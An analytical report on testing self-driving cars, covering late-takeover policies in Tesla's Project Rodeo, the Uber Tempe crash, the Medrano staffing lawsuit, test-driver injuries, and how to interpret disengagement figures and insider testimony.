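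Finally, operators can drive where the engineers need data. Driving on a street full of cyclists, for example, brings unfinished software close to the people it is most likely to hurt.

### What waiting reveals and what it costs

Suppose the software is driving at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) towards a school bus with its stop arm out, and it hasn't started to brake. Once the operator decides to act, the car needs a distance of

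d = vt + v² / 2a

to stop, where v is the speed, t is the operator's reaction time and a is the braking rate. With a reaction time of one second, a comfortable stop at 2 m/s² takes about 58 metres, and an emergency stop at 7 m/s² takes about 26 metres. An operator with an early takeover policy would act at 58 metres. One who waited for the last safe moment would act 2.4 seconds later.

After the early takeover, the engineers know only that the software had not braked by 58 metres. The late takeover largely settles whether the software would have stopped the car, but it leaves no margin for a slow reaction. If the operator reacts half a second later than expected, the car will still be doing about 22 mph when it reaches the point where it should have stopped.

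An early takeover still leaves some evidence of what the car would have done. In the Chinese production cars that Ren and colleagues studied, the model plans a path for the next six seconds, and the car saves the model's outputs along with the video. But the model makes a new plan ten times a second, so it would have made about 24 more during those 2.4 seconds, and any of them could have included braking.

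A late policy can also make a company's published disengagement figures look better, because the software sometimes corrects itself while the operator waits.

### Project Rodeo

In October 2024 Business Insider published an investigation of Project Rodeo, a Tesla test-driving programme. Its reporters interviewed nine current and former test drivers and three Autopilot engineers from California, Florida and Texas, most of whom asked to remain anonymous. Braga (2024) summarises what they said in *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever*.

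The programme had several smaller teams. The "golden manual" team followed the rules of the road strictly and used no driver-assistance features, which is the example driving described above. The "critical intervention" team let the software drive and took over only to prevent a collision. As a result, its cars ran red lights and stop signs, crossed double yellow lines and exceeded speed limits on public roads.

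If drivers took over because they were uncomfortable, supervisors would tell them they had taken over too soon. Even drivers outside the critical-intervention team felt they had to let risky situations continue, and sometimes create them, to keep their jobs.

Some drives were meant to teach the software about pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users. One former tester was driving with his trainer when the car lunged towards a cyclist. He braked about three feet away, and the terrified cyclist jumped off his bike. The trainer called the late reaction "perfect". The tester said it felt as though the goal was almost to simulate an accident and prevent it at the last second.

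None of the nine drivers interviewed had been in a crash involving FSD. This is only partly reassuring, because they are a small and possibly unrepresentative part of the programme. By the rule of three, finding no crashes among nine drivers is consistent with even a quarter of all drivers having crashed.

Business Insider also spoke to people who had worked for Tesla's competitors. Former Waymo staff described testing dangerous situations on closed tracks with dummies. Former staff of Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since shut down, said they took over immediately and that there were usually two people in each car. These accounts suggest that Tesla had alternatives, but they do not show that its rivals never let an error continue on a public road, because a company can give different teams different instructions.

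The investigation describes Tesla's practice up to 2024. The name Project Rodeo was still in use in 2025, when about 300 operators were driving around Austin day and night before the robotaxi launch, according to Reportify's *Insiders reveal how Tesla is preparing for its June robotaxi launch*, but that does not show that the critical-intervention policy was still in force. Complaints about Tesla's testing have continued. *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit* (Richman, 2026) reports on a lawsuit by Javier Medrano, a former manager who oversaw FSD testing in Houston and alleges "systemic" safety defects.

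### John Bernal's account

John Bernal, a former Tesla test operator and data analyst who let Business Insider use his name, said Tesla never told him to break the law deliberately but strongly implied that he should. He said he was trained to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking hard.

Bernal worked at Tesla from August 2020 to February 2022, so he was trained at least two and a half years before the investigation was published. Tesla had not yet moved FSD to an end-to-end model. His account is evidence of an early version of the policy, so readers need the other interviews to judge whether it lasted.

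The circumstances of Bernal's dismissal could have affected what he said later. He tested FSD Beta, the version then available to selected drivers, in his own car for his YouTube channel, AI Addict. Tesla fired him shortly after he posted a video in which his Model 3 hit a bollard. The Drive's *Tesla Fires Autopilot Employee Who Posted FSD Beta Collision to YouTube* describes this as apparently the first confirmed crash with the software. If Bernal was one of the nine drivers, the statement that none of them had crashed presumably covers only their work for Tesla.

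Bernal said that managers told him he "broke Tesla policy" and that the channel was a conflict of interest. InsideEVs reports that a manager had tried to dissuade him from posting critical videos, and that Tesla also cut off his access to FSD Beta. Bernal says he showed only software that Tesla had already released publicly. He had mentioned his employer in a comment under one video, but the channel did not disclose it prominently, according to Teslarati.

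An employee who reviews his employer's product without making that relationship clear to viewers has a conflict of interest. But the timing makes it plausible that Tesla objected mainly to the crash video, and Bernal is the main source for the company's stated reasons. He may well have resented Tesla, but he gave the software credit when it deserved it. A few weeks after his dismissal, he told WBUR (2022) that the car had braked before he could react when a driver cut in front of him. He also said that FSD Beta was nowhere near safe enough for an average consumer.

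### The arguments about waiting

Tesla's engineers wanted to know why the car made bad decisions. One former Autopilot engineer told Business Insider that if operators kept taking over too early, the team never got far enough to understand what had happened. Another compared the software to a child who never learns to ride because a parent is "holding the bike the entire time".

It is misleading to compare waiting to take over with letting a child wobble on a bike. A child learns by wobbling, but a driving model normally learns only when engineers retrain it, so waiting provides evidence for the engineers rather than practice for the car. A child who falls off a bike also mostly hurts himself, while a car crash can hurt other people.

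The first engineer's argument is better, because early takeovers create safety problems of their own. Some will be unnecessary and mark good driving as bad. A company with very nervous operators could therefore end up with a car that hesitates in traffic, and its engineers would struggle to tell real failures from false alarms.

Philip Koopman and Alex Roy, who used to work for the self-driving developer Argo AI, objected to Tesla's approach. The main problem is that a cyclist three feet from the car hasn't agreed to take part in the test, unlike the operator, who is also paid for it. The policy also depends on operators reacting correctly at the last moment, hour after hour. One driver told Business Insider that he ran on adrenaline for his whole eight-hour shift, which is a poor state for making split-second decisions.

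Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser to NHTSA, thought such tactics were probably common in the industry. She may be right, since every developer needs to know what its software does after an error. But the former Cruise staff described the opposite policy, and the tactics could be dangerous even if they are common.

Late takeovers also make poor training examples, because a model that copies an operator's last-moment braking learns to brake late. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by editing the recordings. Their program moved the human's correction earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds to produce up to five alternative paths for the car. It also generated variations on the model's own plans, in case the takeover had been unnecessary. A second model, trained on good driving and past takeovers, then scored the alternatives.

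The program replaced the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if an alternative scored clearly higher. It did so in about 34% of the cases the researchers sampled. The retrained model got through 75.3% of the test scenes when only the half-second shift was available, and 81.5% when all five were. So engineers can teach a car to react earlier without first letting it come close to hitting someone, at least in simulated tests. They may still want to know how bad the original error would have been, and for that they need a way to continue the drive with no people involved.

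### Replaying the moment in simulation

In a replay, engineers load the recorded scene, return control to the software at the moment of the takeover, and see what it does. If this works, an operator can take over early and the company still finds out whether the car would have stopped for the bus.

Researchers can already do something close to this. Ren and colleagues ran their tests on simulations of 596 reconstructed takeover scenes, without putting any pedestrians at risk. In one scene, a pedestrian stepped into the car's path. The original model braked at only about 2.5 m/s² and hit the simulated pedestrian, while the retrained one braked earlier and harder and nearly stopped.

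The original model succeeded in about 71% of the simulated scenes, even though a human had taken over in the real versions. Many of those takeovers may not have been needed to prevent a collision. The simulation may also have been too easy. The other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the test car did, and those paths were partly responses to the human's driving. The checks covered collisions and hitting curbs, so a car that missed its turn could still pass.

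Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call the second problem false confidence. A simulator can also cause false alarms, when the software fails in the simulation but would have coped on the road. Of the 235 studies they reviewed on the differences between simulated and real tests, only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as how realistic the sensor data was and how the car behaved. Realistic pictures alone do not show that a car would get the same result in a real test, so the 99.7% realism score that Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, reports for the self-driving truck developer Waabi doesn't show whether a replay can be trusted in a particular case.

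Some newer simulators use video generated by an AI model, which developers call a world model. Waymo (2026) uses one for "what if" questions, such as whether a car that yielded could safely have kept going. It reports that older methods, which reconstruct a scene from recorded images, break down visually when the simulated route departs too far from the original. Waymo says its world model stays realistic in such cases because it can generate what the cameras didn't record.

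But a realistic video may show events that did not happen. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a conventional simulator, where the same scene could be rerun with a different action by the car to get the correct outcome. In many of the 186 cases, another vehicle pulled out of a side street or cut in. A score of 0 meant that the generated video matched a version without the event, and 1 meant that it matched the correct version.

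| Information given to the world model | Vista | DrivingWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier footage and the car's new path | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| The same, plus footage of what actually happened next | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Both models tended to leave out the event when they had only the earlier footage. This matters less for takeovers, because the cameras keep running after the operator takes the wheel, so engineers have the later footage. However, the test covered only one second, and the other vehicles followed a script. Replaying the early takeover at the school bus would require at least 2.4 seconds, during which other people could react. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed but keeps walking in the replay.

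How well a replay can replace waiting to take over therefore depends on the situation. At a red light or a stopped school bus, the engineers mainly need to know whether the software would have braked, which depends little on how anyone else reacts. A replay is probably good enough there, so it is hard to justify letting a real car run the light. A replay is much less reliable for a close pass with a cyclist, who might swerve, brake or fall. But waiting is also most dangerous in those cases, so it is better to test them with a dummy on a closed track than with a real cyclist on the road.

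Someone still has to check the simulator against reality. Cummings told Axios (*Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, 2026) that only testing can show whether world models are good enough, and that companies are not doing enough of it. Tesla might not need operators to delay taking over for this, since some of its customers will react late and their cars can record the result.

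The engineers' case was stronger when Bernal worked at Tesla than it is now. By October 2025 Tesla had its own world model, which can reproduce real drives and add dangerous events to them, according to *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (King of Computer Media, 2025), an account of a talk by Elluswamy. A summary posted by Sawyer Merritt, who covers Tesla on social media, adds that the company replays past failures to check whether a new model handles them better. Neither account gives figures for how often the replays match what happens on the road.

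### What rules and companies require now

California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026. The regulations published by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles require a company with a "drivered testing permit" to have a test driver in the vehicle on public roads. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that manufacturers must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply for deployment. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

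Having a driver on board doesn't determine how soon that driver should take over, and a mileage requirement doesn't encourage early takeovers. The rules also may not cover every test of FSD, because Tesla sells it as driver assistance. For the same reason, an operator who follows a supervisor's instructions to let the car run a red light may be the one who gets the ticket.

Tesla has also changed what FSD does after certain errors. It used to hand control to the driver immediately, but since an update around the start of 2026 it has kept trying to recover by itself, as Hurd (2026) explains in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin 'Without Safety Monitors'*. Roy saw this happen twice in January 2026 on a drive from Los Angeles to New York, which he completed without a takeover. The feature gives engineers more of the recording they want, but the driver now has to judge whether the recovery is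 working.

When Tesla removed safety monitors from some Austin robotaxis in January 2026, it had them follow in other cars. Tesla has also told Senator Ed Markey that its remote operators may drive a robotaxi directly, but only as a last resort and at up to 10 mph. That is fast enough to move a stranded car out of the way, but far too slow for a last-second intervention in traffic. According to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, the company declined to tell Markey how often these takeovers happen, saying the number would reveal trade secrets.

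## Staffing test fleets and reading takeover figures

Any takeover policy depends on an operator who is watching the road. On the night of 18 March 2018, the operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, was looking at her phone, and the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the street. Uber later sold its self-driving unit, and the software is long out of use, but the investigation remains one of the most detailed public accounts of how a company staffed its test cars.

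In its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the NTSB found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software's designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, so an operator with a one-second reaction time could have stopped it by deciding to brake 2.4 seconds before the impact. The car's operator looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

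Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then cut the crew to one and gave that person both jobs. A camera filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. A few days before the crash, a manager warned colleagues about the programme's safety. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's weak oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber then went back to two operators and began monitoring their attention in real time after the crash.

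### Attention, shifts and crew size

Watching software drive is hard, and it gets harder as the software improves. An operator who averages 30 mph for eight hours covers 240 miles. If the software makes a dangerous error every 100 miles, the operator has to act two or three times per shift. If it makes one every 1,000 miles, four shifts may pass without an error, and the operator still has to react within a second or so when one occurs.

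People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Driving is more varied than watching a pointer, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it suggests that regular breaks matter as well as the total length of a shift.

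Tired operators also produce worse records. They take over later, and they leave things out of notes written at the end of a shift. An inattentive operator's log can look better than a careful operator's, because errors that nobody noticed aren't recorded.

A second person can write notes while the first watches the road, and can record errors that didn't need a takeover. But a company with a fixed wage bill gets roughly half as many miles with two people in each car. They may also chat, or each may assume that the other is paying attention. A camera that sounds an alarm when the operator looks away is cheaper, but it can only detect where someone is looking, so it can miss a bored operator who is staring straight ahead.

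Supervisors also affect the record, because they can review clips and ride along to check whether operators apply the takeover policy in the same way. Without those checks, one operator may take over when uncomfortable and another only when a crash is close, and engineers will count both as the same event.

### Javier Medrano's lawsuit

Medrano, the former manager of Tesla's FSD testing in Houston, alleges that this kind of supervision failed there. He sued Tesla in federal court in Houston on 27 July 2026, without a lawyer. According to finanzen.ch's *Tesla-Aktie im Blick* (2026), he argues that Tesla broke the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act by dismissing him while its personnel department was still examining his safety concerns. He wants his job back, lost pay and damages.

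The Independent's Spanish edition gives the fullest account of the complaint in *Probadores de autos autónomos de Tesla habrían estado tan saturados*. Medrano says he joined Tesla in October 2023 and became the only operations manager for the Houston tests eight months later. His group then grew from 15 operators to 38, who kept the cars running day and night in three shifts. He was supposed to review driving footage, ride with operators every week and deal with safety incidents. He says he worked 60 to 80 hours a week and that much of the work went undone.

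The complaint describes a ratio of 15 operators to one manager as Tesla's mandatory safety baseline. The evidence reported by The Independent is a May 2024 chat message in which the director of Autopilot told managers he wanted around one lead for every 15 drivers. That ratio could be a binding rule or a staffing target, and the difference matters to the claim that Tesla broke its own safety policy.

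Spread evenly over three shifts, the 38 operators in the 38:1 figure come to about 13 per shift, and fewer once days off are counted. If the baseline meant one lead for every 15 people on duty, it may not have been exceeded on any shift. The more serious allegation is that most shifts had no manager of their own. The Next Web's *Tesla whistleblower describes dangerous understaffing while testing Full Self-Driving in Houston* reports that, according to the suit, other cities had several safety leads per shift.

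If Medrano rode with one operator a week, each of the 38 would have had a supervisor in the car about once every nine months. With 15 operators, the gap would have been about three and a half months. Supervision would have been infrequent either way, but the longer gap leaves more time for bad habits to develop.

At 2:05 a.m. on 30 March 2025, one of the test cars was in a collision and its operator phoned Medrano. The complaint says he took the call "while physically asleep", laughed and gave unsafe guidance. It says he had asked for time off days earlier, calling the request his "S.O.S signal". The operator stayed at the scene for an hour, and a person who seemed impaired approached her there. Medrano told the personnel department the next day that he had no memory of the call. He alleges that a representative suggested putting his phone on "Do Not Disturb".

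News reports describe the collision differently. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving manager describes scary conditions in robotaxi testing* reports that the test car hit a member of the public, which sounds like a pedestrian. But in *New Lawsuit From Tesla Manager Calls Self-Driving EVs 'Rolling Hazards'*, Kenney (2026) writes that another vehicle sideswiped the test car, and finanzen.ch reports the same. The Independent describes an accident with a member of the driving public, which fits a sideswipe and may explain the confusion. If another driver hit the test car, the collision is weak evidence that FSD or the staffing caused a crash. If the account is true, the collision is better evidence that an operator in trouble at night had nobody fit to help her.

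Tesla dismissed Medrano on 1 May 2025. According to the complaint, the director criticised him for not delegating, and had earlier warned him about a performance rating of 2.5 out of 5. Tesla could therefore argue that it removed a struggling manager. Medrano says he had nobody to delegate to. He also alleges that Tesla promoted one of his subordinates to replace him and flew in two team leads from Dallas to help. That would support his claim of understaffing, unless the team leads came only for the handover.

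CleanTechnica's *Fired Tesla Robotaxi Supervisor Files Suit In Houston* (2026) finds parts of the story bizarre, especially the phone call. Medrano's admission to the call is slightly more credible because it embarrasses him, but blaming exhaustion also helps his case. Staff rosters, phone records and his emails could settle most of the dispute about workload without anyone having to trust him or Tesla.

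Tesla did not respond to The Independent's request for comment. The court scheduled an initial pretrial conference for 19 November 2026. The press does not appear to have reported its outcome or any formal answer from Tesla, so all of this remains one side's account.

The suit adds less to the evidence about late takeovers than it might seem to. The Independent describes the Houston staff as critical-intervention operators on Tesla's Rodeo team. If that is right, the critical-intervention team still existed in 2025, not just the Rodeo name. But The Independent's account of operators waiting until the last second comes from Business Insider's earlier investigation, so it is not independent confirmation.

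### Injuries to test drivers

Operators can get hurt without a collision. TechCrunch reviewed injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety regulator, for people who test cars for Waymo and Zoox. The records from 2024 and 2025 include whiplash and sprains after hard braking or sudden swerves.

Secondary reports give different totals, largely because they count different things. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* gives at least 24 injuries over the two years. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* gives 11, but that figure covers only 2025 and only Transdev, a contractor that employs testers for Waymo in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* gives "upwards of 20" for both companies,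 a looser version of SlashGear's total. The best reading is therefore at least 24 injuries in all, presumably including Transdev's 11.

Not all 24 injuries can be attributed to software that braked for no reason. SlashGear links the whole total to sudden braking and swerving, but Gizmodo says only that many of the injuries involved them, and that some of Waymo's happened at service depots. BGR describes a Transdev driver in Phoenix who missed more than 150 days of work after unexplained braking, and at least two other Transdev cases in which the car braked hard for no clear reason.

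Waymo told TechCrunch that safety was its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles its cars have driven with human operators. Zoox said it took injuries seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles driven. Mileage does matter, because Gizmodo reports that injuries rose as Waymo and others expanded their testing, and the total could have risen even if each mile had become no more dangerous. But neither company gave the test miles for the same years and workforce, which are needed to check this.

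The records also have gaps. US employers generally have to record an injury only if it requires time off work, a change of duties or treatment beyond first aid, so a sore neck that lasts an evening doesn't count. Transdev reports its own staff's injuries, so someone who searched only for "Waymo" could miss them.

### Why a car brakes for nothing

Zoox drivers described their cars braking abruptly for debris that did not exist. This suggests a false positive, meaning that the perception software detected an object that was not there or classified something harmless as an obstacle. One possible cause is training data that included few clips of steam, blowing leaves or plastic bags, or in which labellers had marked such things as solid objects.

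Even very accurate software can often brake for obstacles that aren't there. Suppose a car checks for obstacles ten times a second. At an average of 30 mph, it takes about 333 hours to drive 10,000 miles and makes 12 million checks along the way. If one check in a million wrongly reports an obstacle and the car brakes each time, it will brake for nothing 12 times.

Engineers could require three detections in a row, which would remove most momentary glitches. But at 30 mph the car would travel another 2.7 metres before it began to brake for a real child, and the change wouldn't help much with a cloud of steam that looks solid for a whole second. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off. Worried about false alarms, they made the software wait one second before emergency braking, and in Tempe that second began only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

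Needless braking can have causes other than perception errors. Zoox's test cars also stopped suddenly during "nogo" events, in which the self-driving system shuts down because of an internal problem. In other cases, the software might correctly detect a pedestrian but wrongly predict that she will step into the road. An injury record that lists only "unexplained braking" doesn't show which of these happened, so engineers would need the sensor data and the software's outputs from just before the stop.

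Zoox has had trouble with sudden braking since at least 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA had opened an investigation into Zoox after two of its vehicles braked suddenly and motorcycles hit them from behind. Zoox issued a recall for unexpected hard braking in 2025, but its test drivers told TechCrunch that their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026. The remedy may have been incomplete, but test cars also run unfinished software, which can bring back an old problem.

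Takeover records can miss these braking events because the car may have finished braking and driven on by the time the operator reacts. The injury log then contains evidence missing from the disengagement count, and that evidence remains whatever the takeover policy is.

### How to read a disengagement figure

Companies and journalists often divide miles driven by the number of takeovers. The result depends on how well the software drives and on when operators take over.

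Suppose the software makes 100 errors in 10,000 miles, and 10 of them would end in a crash if nobody took over. The other 90 would be harmless, such as a late lane change that other drivers adjust to.

| What the operators do | Takeovers | Crashes | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over at every error | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait, and take over only to prevent a crash | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Wait, but react too late once | 9 | 1 | 1,111 |

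The software is the same in every row. Waiting makes it look ten times better, and the crash in the last row improves the figure further. (A company might count the failed takeover as well, but the result would still be no worse than in the second row.)

Google's first disengagement report to California, from the project that became Waymo, shows how much a takeover rate can depend on which events are counted. It covered 424,331 miles between September 2014 and November 2015 and listed 341 disengagements, or one per 1,244 miles. In 69 of them, the operator had taken over for safety, which is one per 6,150 miles. Google replayed those 69 in simulation and found that the car would have hit something in 13, or one per 32,641 miles. The last figure comes closest to a crash rate, but it depends on how accurate the simulator is.

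The choice of route can have as large an effect. In another invented example, a company replaces version A of its software with version B, which makes errors 25% more often on every kind of road. The company also moves most of its testing from city streets to freeways.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| City driving | 8,000 miles, 160 errors | 2,000 miles, 50 errors |
| Freeway driving | 2,000 miles, 4 errors | 8,000 miles, 20 errors |
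| Total errors | 164 | 70 |
| Miles per error | 61 | 143 |

The worse version appears more than twice as good, even if operators take over at every error. Separate figures for cities and freeways would show the problem. Weather, time of day and traffic can distort a comparison in the same way.

An annual average also mixes software versions. If a car drives 5,000 miles with one error per 50 miles and then, after an update, 5,000 miles with one per 200, the average is one per 80, which describes neither version. Looking only at the newest version is better in principle, but it may not have driven far. By the rule of three, 2,000 miles without a takeover is consistent with a true rate as high as one per 670 miles. Even with the ten takeovers in the first table, the long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from about 540 to 2,100 miles per takeover.

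To compare two takeover figures fairly, a reader needs to know the takeover policy, road types, software version and number of takeovers behind each. A former operator may be a better source on the policy than anything the company publishes. Someone who says "we were told to let it go" is describing how the company produced its figure, even if they never saw it.

### What companies have to report

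California's annual disengagement reports made takeover figures famous. The original rules required a company with a testing permit to report each time its technology failed or safety required the test driver to take immediate control. The company decided whether safety had required a takeover. The reports didn't cover supervised driving with Tesla's FSD, so they never allowed a fair comparison between Tesla and Waymo.

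In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing these reports with more regular ones on system failures, hard braking and vehicles stuck in the road. California has now approved its revised rules, so the annual disengagement tables will probably be phased out, although companies and journalists will no doubt keep quoting the old ones. Hard-braking reports would be an improvement because they don't depend on when an operator decides to act. They would still need context, since braking hard is sometimes correct, such as when a child is in the road.

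Tesla and other driverless-car companies have withheld how often remote staff step in. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies for the figure, including Waymo and Zoox, and all refused. A service could therefore report no takeovers while depending heavily on remote staff.

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common standard for comparing companies' safety claims because their data are inconsistent. For driverless services, crashes per mile are a better measure than takeovers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. Crash rates are much less useful for judging a test fleet, because a low rate may only reflect the operators' skill.

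## Establishing what an insider was in a position to know

A former test operator may remember exactly when her supervisors told her to take the wheel without knowing how often the software crashes. An insider account is a statement about a company's practices by a current or former employee or contractor. It usually mixes what the person saw with what colleagues told them and what they concluded. Even an honest witness can be wrong about things they had no chance to observe at work, so it helps to work out what they could have known before asking whether they are telling the truth.

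### Role, dates, software version and access

The person's role is a good place to start.

| Role | Can usually attest directly | Usually can't attest from the job alone |
|---|---|---|
| Data labeller | What the assigned clips showed, the labelling rules, which projects had priority | How many miles lay behind the clips, what other teams saw |
| Test operator | How the car behaved on their own drives, the takeover policy, training and shifts | Why the software made an error, how it drove elsewhere |
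| Operations manager | Staffing, schedules and incident reports in their own city | The cause of a software error, practice in other cities |
| Engineer | How their part of the system worked, test results they had access to, known faults | Other parts of the system, what labellers and operators did each day |
| Executive | Decisions, budgets, targets, the reports they received | What individual clips showed, what their staff left out of those reports |

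These are only rough guides, because people also learn things outside their own work. In Tesla's Utah labelling office, for example, labellers could see a fleet-wide figure for the miles between driver takeovers on two large screens. One former employee told Reuters that the figure went "up and down like the stock market" with no consistent improvement. But this is one person's memory of a trend, and the figure could have changed because people drove in different places or took over more or less readily.

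The dates and software version matter because a fault may since have disappeared or come back. Reuters doesn't say when each labeller worked at Tesla, probably to protect them, but some claims contain clues to their dates. For example, one labeller's account of speeding refers to the period after Tesla introduced "Mad Max" mode. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* (2025) reports that Tesla released the mode with FSD version 14.1.2 in October 2025. The labeller must therefore have seen those clips between then and the Reuters article's publication in May 2026. The claim about a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone is much harder to date.

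Tesla began releasing version 15 to selected owners on 21 November 2026. In its announcement, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the company says the new version handles safety-critical cases 25 times better. The labellers' accounts all concern earlier versions, so they can't confirm or refute that. But if a labeller saw the same fault persist through several updates, that would be a reason to doubt that the next update had fixed it.

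A person's access also depends on where they worked. In *Article 39*, a collection of safety figures prepared for European regulators, Tesla writes that it trains the engineering operators in its European test fleet to use FSD "with as little human input as possible". A former operator from Texas could describe the policy there but probably couldn't confirm the European one.

The last step is to separate what the person saw from what they heard or concluded. Richman reports that Javier Medrano, who managed Tesla's test operators in Houston, alleges "severe, systemic safety oversight defects". He can attest directly to his own hours and the number of operators he supervised. But "systemic" is a conclusion, and to support it he would need to explain how he knew what happened in other cities.

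### How Reuters gathered its evidence

The Reuters investigation of May 2026 is a good case to practise on because it combines several kinds of witness. The reporters interviewed nine former Tesla labellers, one former Tesla self-driving engineer, and 11 traffic-safety researchers, who reviewed the method behind Tesla's published safety statistics. Reuters did not review the videos the labellers described, so its account of the footage depends on their memories. Tesla did not respond to detailed questions.

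Without inside access, the researchers could use Tesla's published method and federal data to judge whether it had compared similar kinds of crash. Their criticism doesn't depend on the labellers being right. The labellers' evidence is about what the failures looked like and how Tesla dealt with them.

The article also quotes a veteran self-driving engineer who had reviewed Tesla crash data for years and called the company's safety claims "bullshit". The engineer was better placed than a labeller to judge those claims, although the article doesn't specify which data they used. A letter to NHTSA from the Office of Senator Markey (2026) attributes the engineer's advice not to trust Musk to "another former employee" in a paragraph about labellers, so a reader would probably take it for a labeller's opinion.

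The number of witnesses differs from claim to claim. Five former employees told Reuters that specific teams worked on FSD's problems with school buses, which is evidence that Tesla knew of a problem. Only two of them said they had seen clips of FSD failing to stop for a school bus, so the other three shouldn't be counted as eyewitnesses to the failure. Former staff also described a clip of a Tesla hitting a concrete wall, but added that the footage didn't show whether anyone was hurt.

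### Who saw which clips

Tesla's managers gave labellers only the clips for their own assignments. Three former employees said that one team in Palo Alto, California, concentrated on near misses with pedestrians. One of them said it was known informally as the "trauma team". Its members had special permission to view the footage. Engineers guarded these clips closely, though one person said some occasionally "slipped through" to other teams.

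This arrangement could give a labeller in another team too favourable an impression. Suppose the fleet uploads 1,000 near misses with pedestrians in a year, and 990 go to the special team. A labeller elsewhere might see one of the other ten, or none, and reasonably conclude that FSD was good with pedestrians. Someone on the special team would see near misses all day and could easily believe that FSD was constantly about to hit people.

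The selection of clips within a project can also make a failure look more common than it is. In another invented example, the software meets 10,000 stopped school buses and fails to stop for 10 of them. Engineers send a labeller all 10 failures, along with 10 correct stops for comparison. The software fails in half of the labeller's clips, although its true failure rate is one in 1,000.

A clip's description can mislead too. Tesla used an on-screen menu to ask owners why they had taken over, but dropped it in version 15. Many owners were so annoyed by the menu that they chose "Critical" every time, according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026). A former employee who remembers how many takeovers were marked "Critical" might therefore overestimate how many were serious, but someone who watched the clips could tell which ones were.

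Restricted access also explains why honest colleagues can disagree. The National's *Tesla workers shared sensitive images and videos from customer cars* (2023) carried an earlier Reuters investigation into labellers who passed around customers' private footage. Some former employees said they had only seen sharing for legitimate work, such as asking a supervisor for help. Both groups could have been right about their own part of the office. Similarly, a labeller who says "I never saw FSD miss a school bus" gives very little evidence that it never did, unless school buses were part of their work.

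Some coverage of the 2026 investigation ignored these limits. The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla's self-driving AI won't ride in it* (2026) described labellers as "the closest to the raw performance data" and said they saw failures "daily", where Reuters had written "regularly". Futurism was inclined to believe the labellers because they had access to terabytes of footage. But a large collection is no more representative than a small one if engineers chose the clips for the same reasons, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from the clips alone.

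### The missing denominator

Suppose a labeller sees 500 dangerous clips in a year. That is about two every working day, and anyone would find it alarming. If the clips are all the dangerous events in 5 million miles of driving, the rate is

500 / 5,000,000 = one per 10,000 miles.

If they are all the dangerous events in 5 billion miles, it is

500 / 5,000,000,000 = one per 10 million miles.

The labeller's experience would be the same at either rate, but someone who drives 12,500 miles a year would meet such an event about every ten months at the higher rate and every 800 years at the lower one.

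The larger figure is close to the real scale of FSD. Teslarati reports that owners drove 2.25 billion miles with it in 2024 and 4.25 billion in 2025. This growth makes it hard for a labeller to judge whether the software is improving. If the fleet produced the same number of dangerous events in both years, the rate per mile fell by almost half, but a labeller would have noticed no change.

A labeller doesn't know the total number of events. If 300 labellers each saw 500 different dangerous clips, there would be 150,000 events, or one per 33,000 miles over 5 billion miles. If they all saw the same 500, the rate would be one per 10 million miles. Neither total includes events that no upload trigger caught.

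Tesla's own figures show that a frightening number of events can occur even when the rate is fairly low. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a crash seems imminent. In *Article 39*, Tesla reports about 67,400 activations during 1.9 billion miles of FSD driving in North America in the first ten months of 2025. Someone who watched them all would have seen more than 200 a day. But the rate was only one per 28,000 miles, compared with one per 5,300 in Teslas that people drove themselves with the same safety features. Part of this gap exists because FSD is used more on highways, but its rate was still 73% to 84% lower on each type of road.

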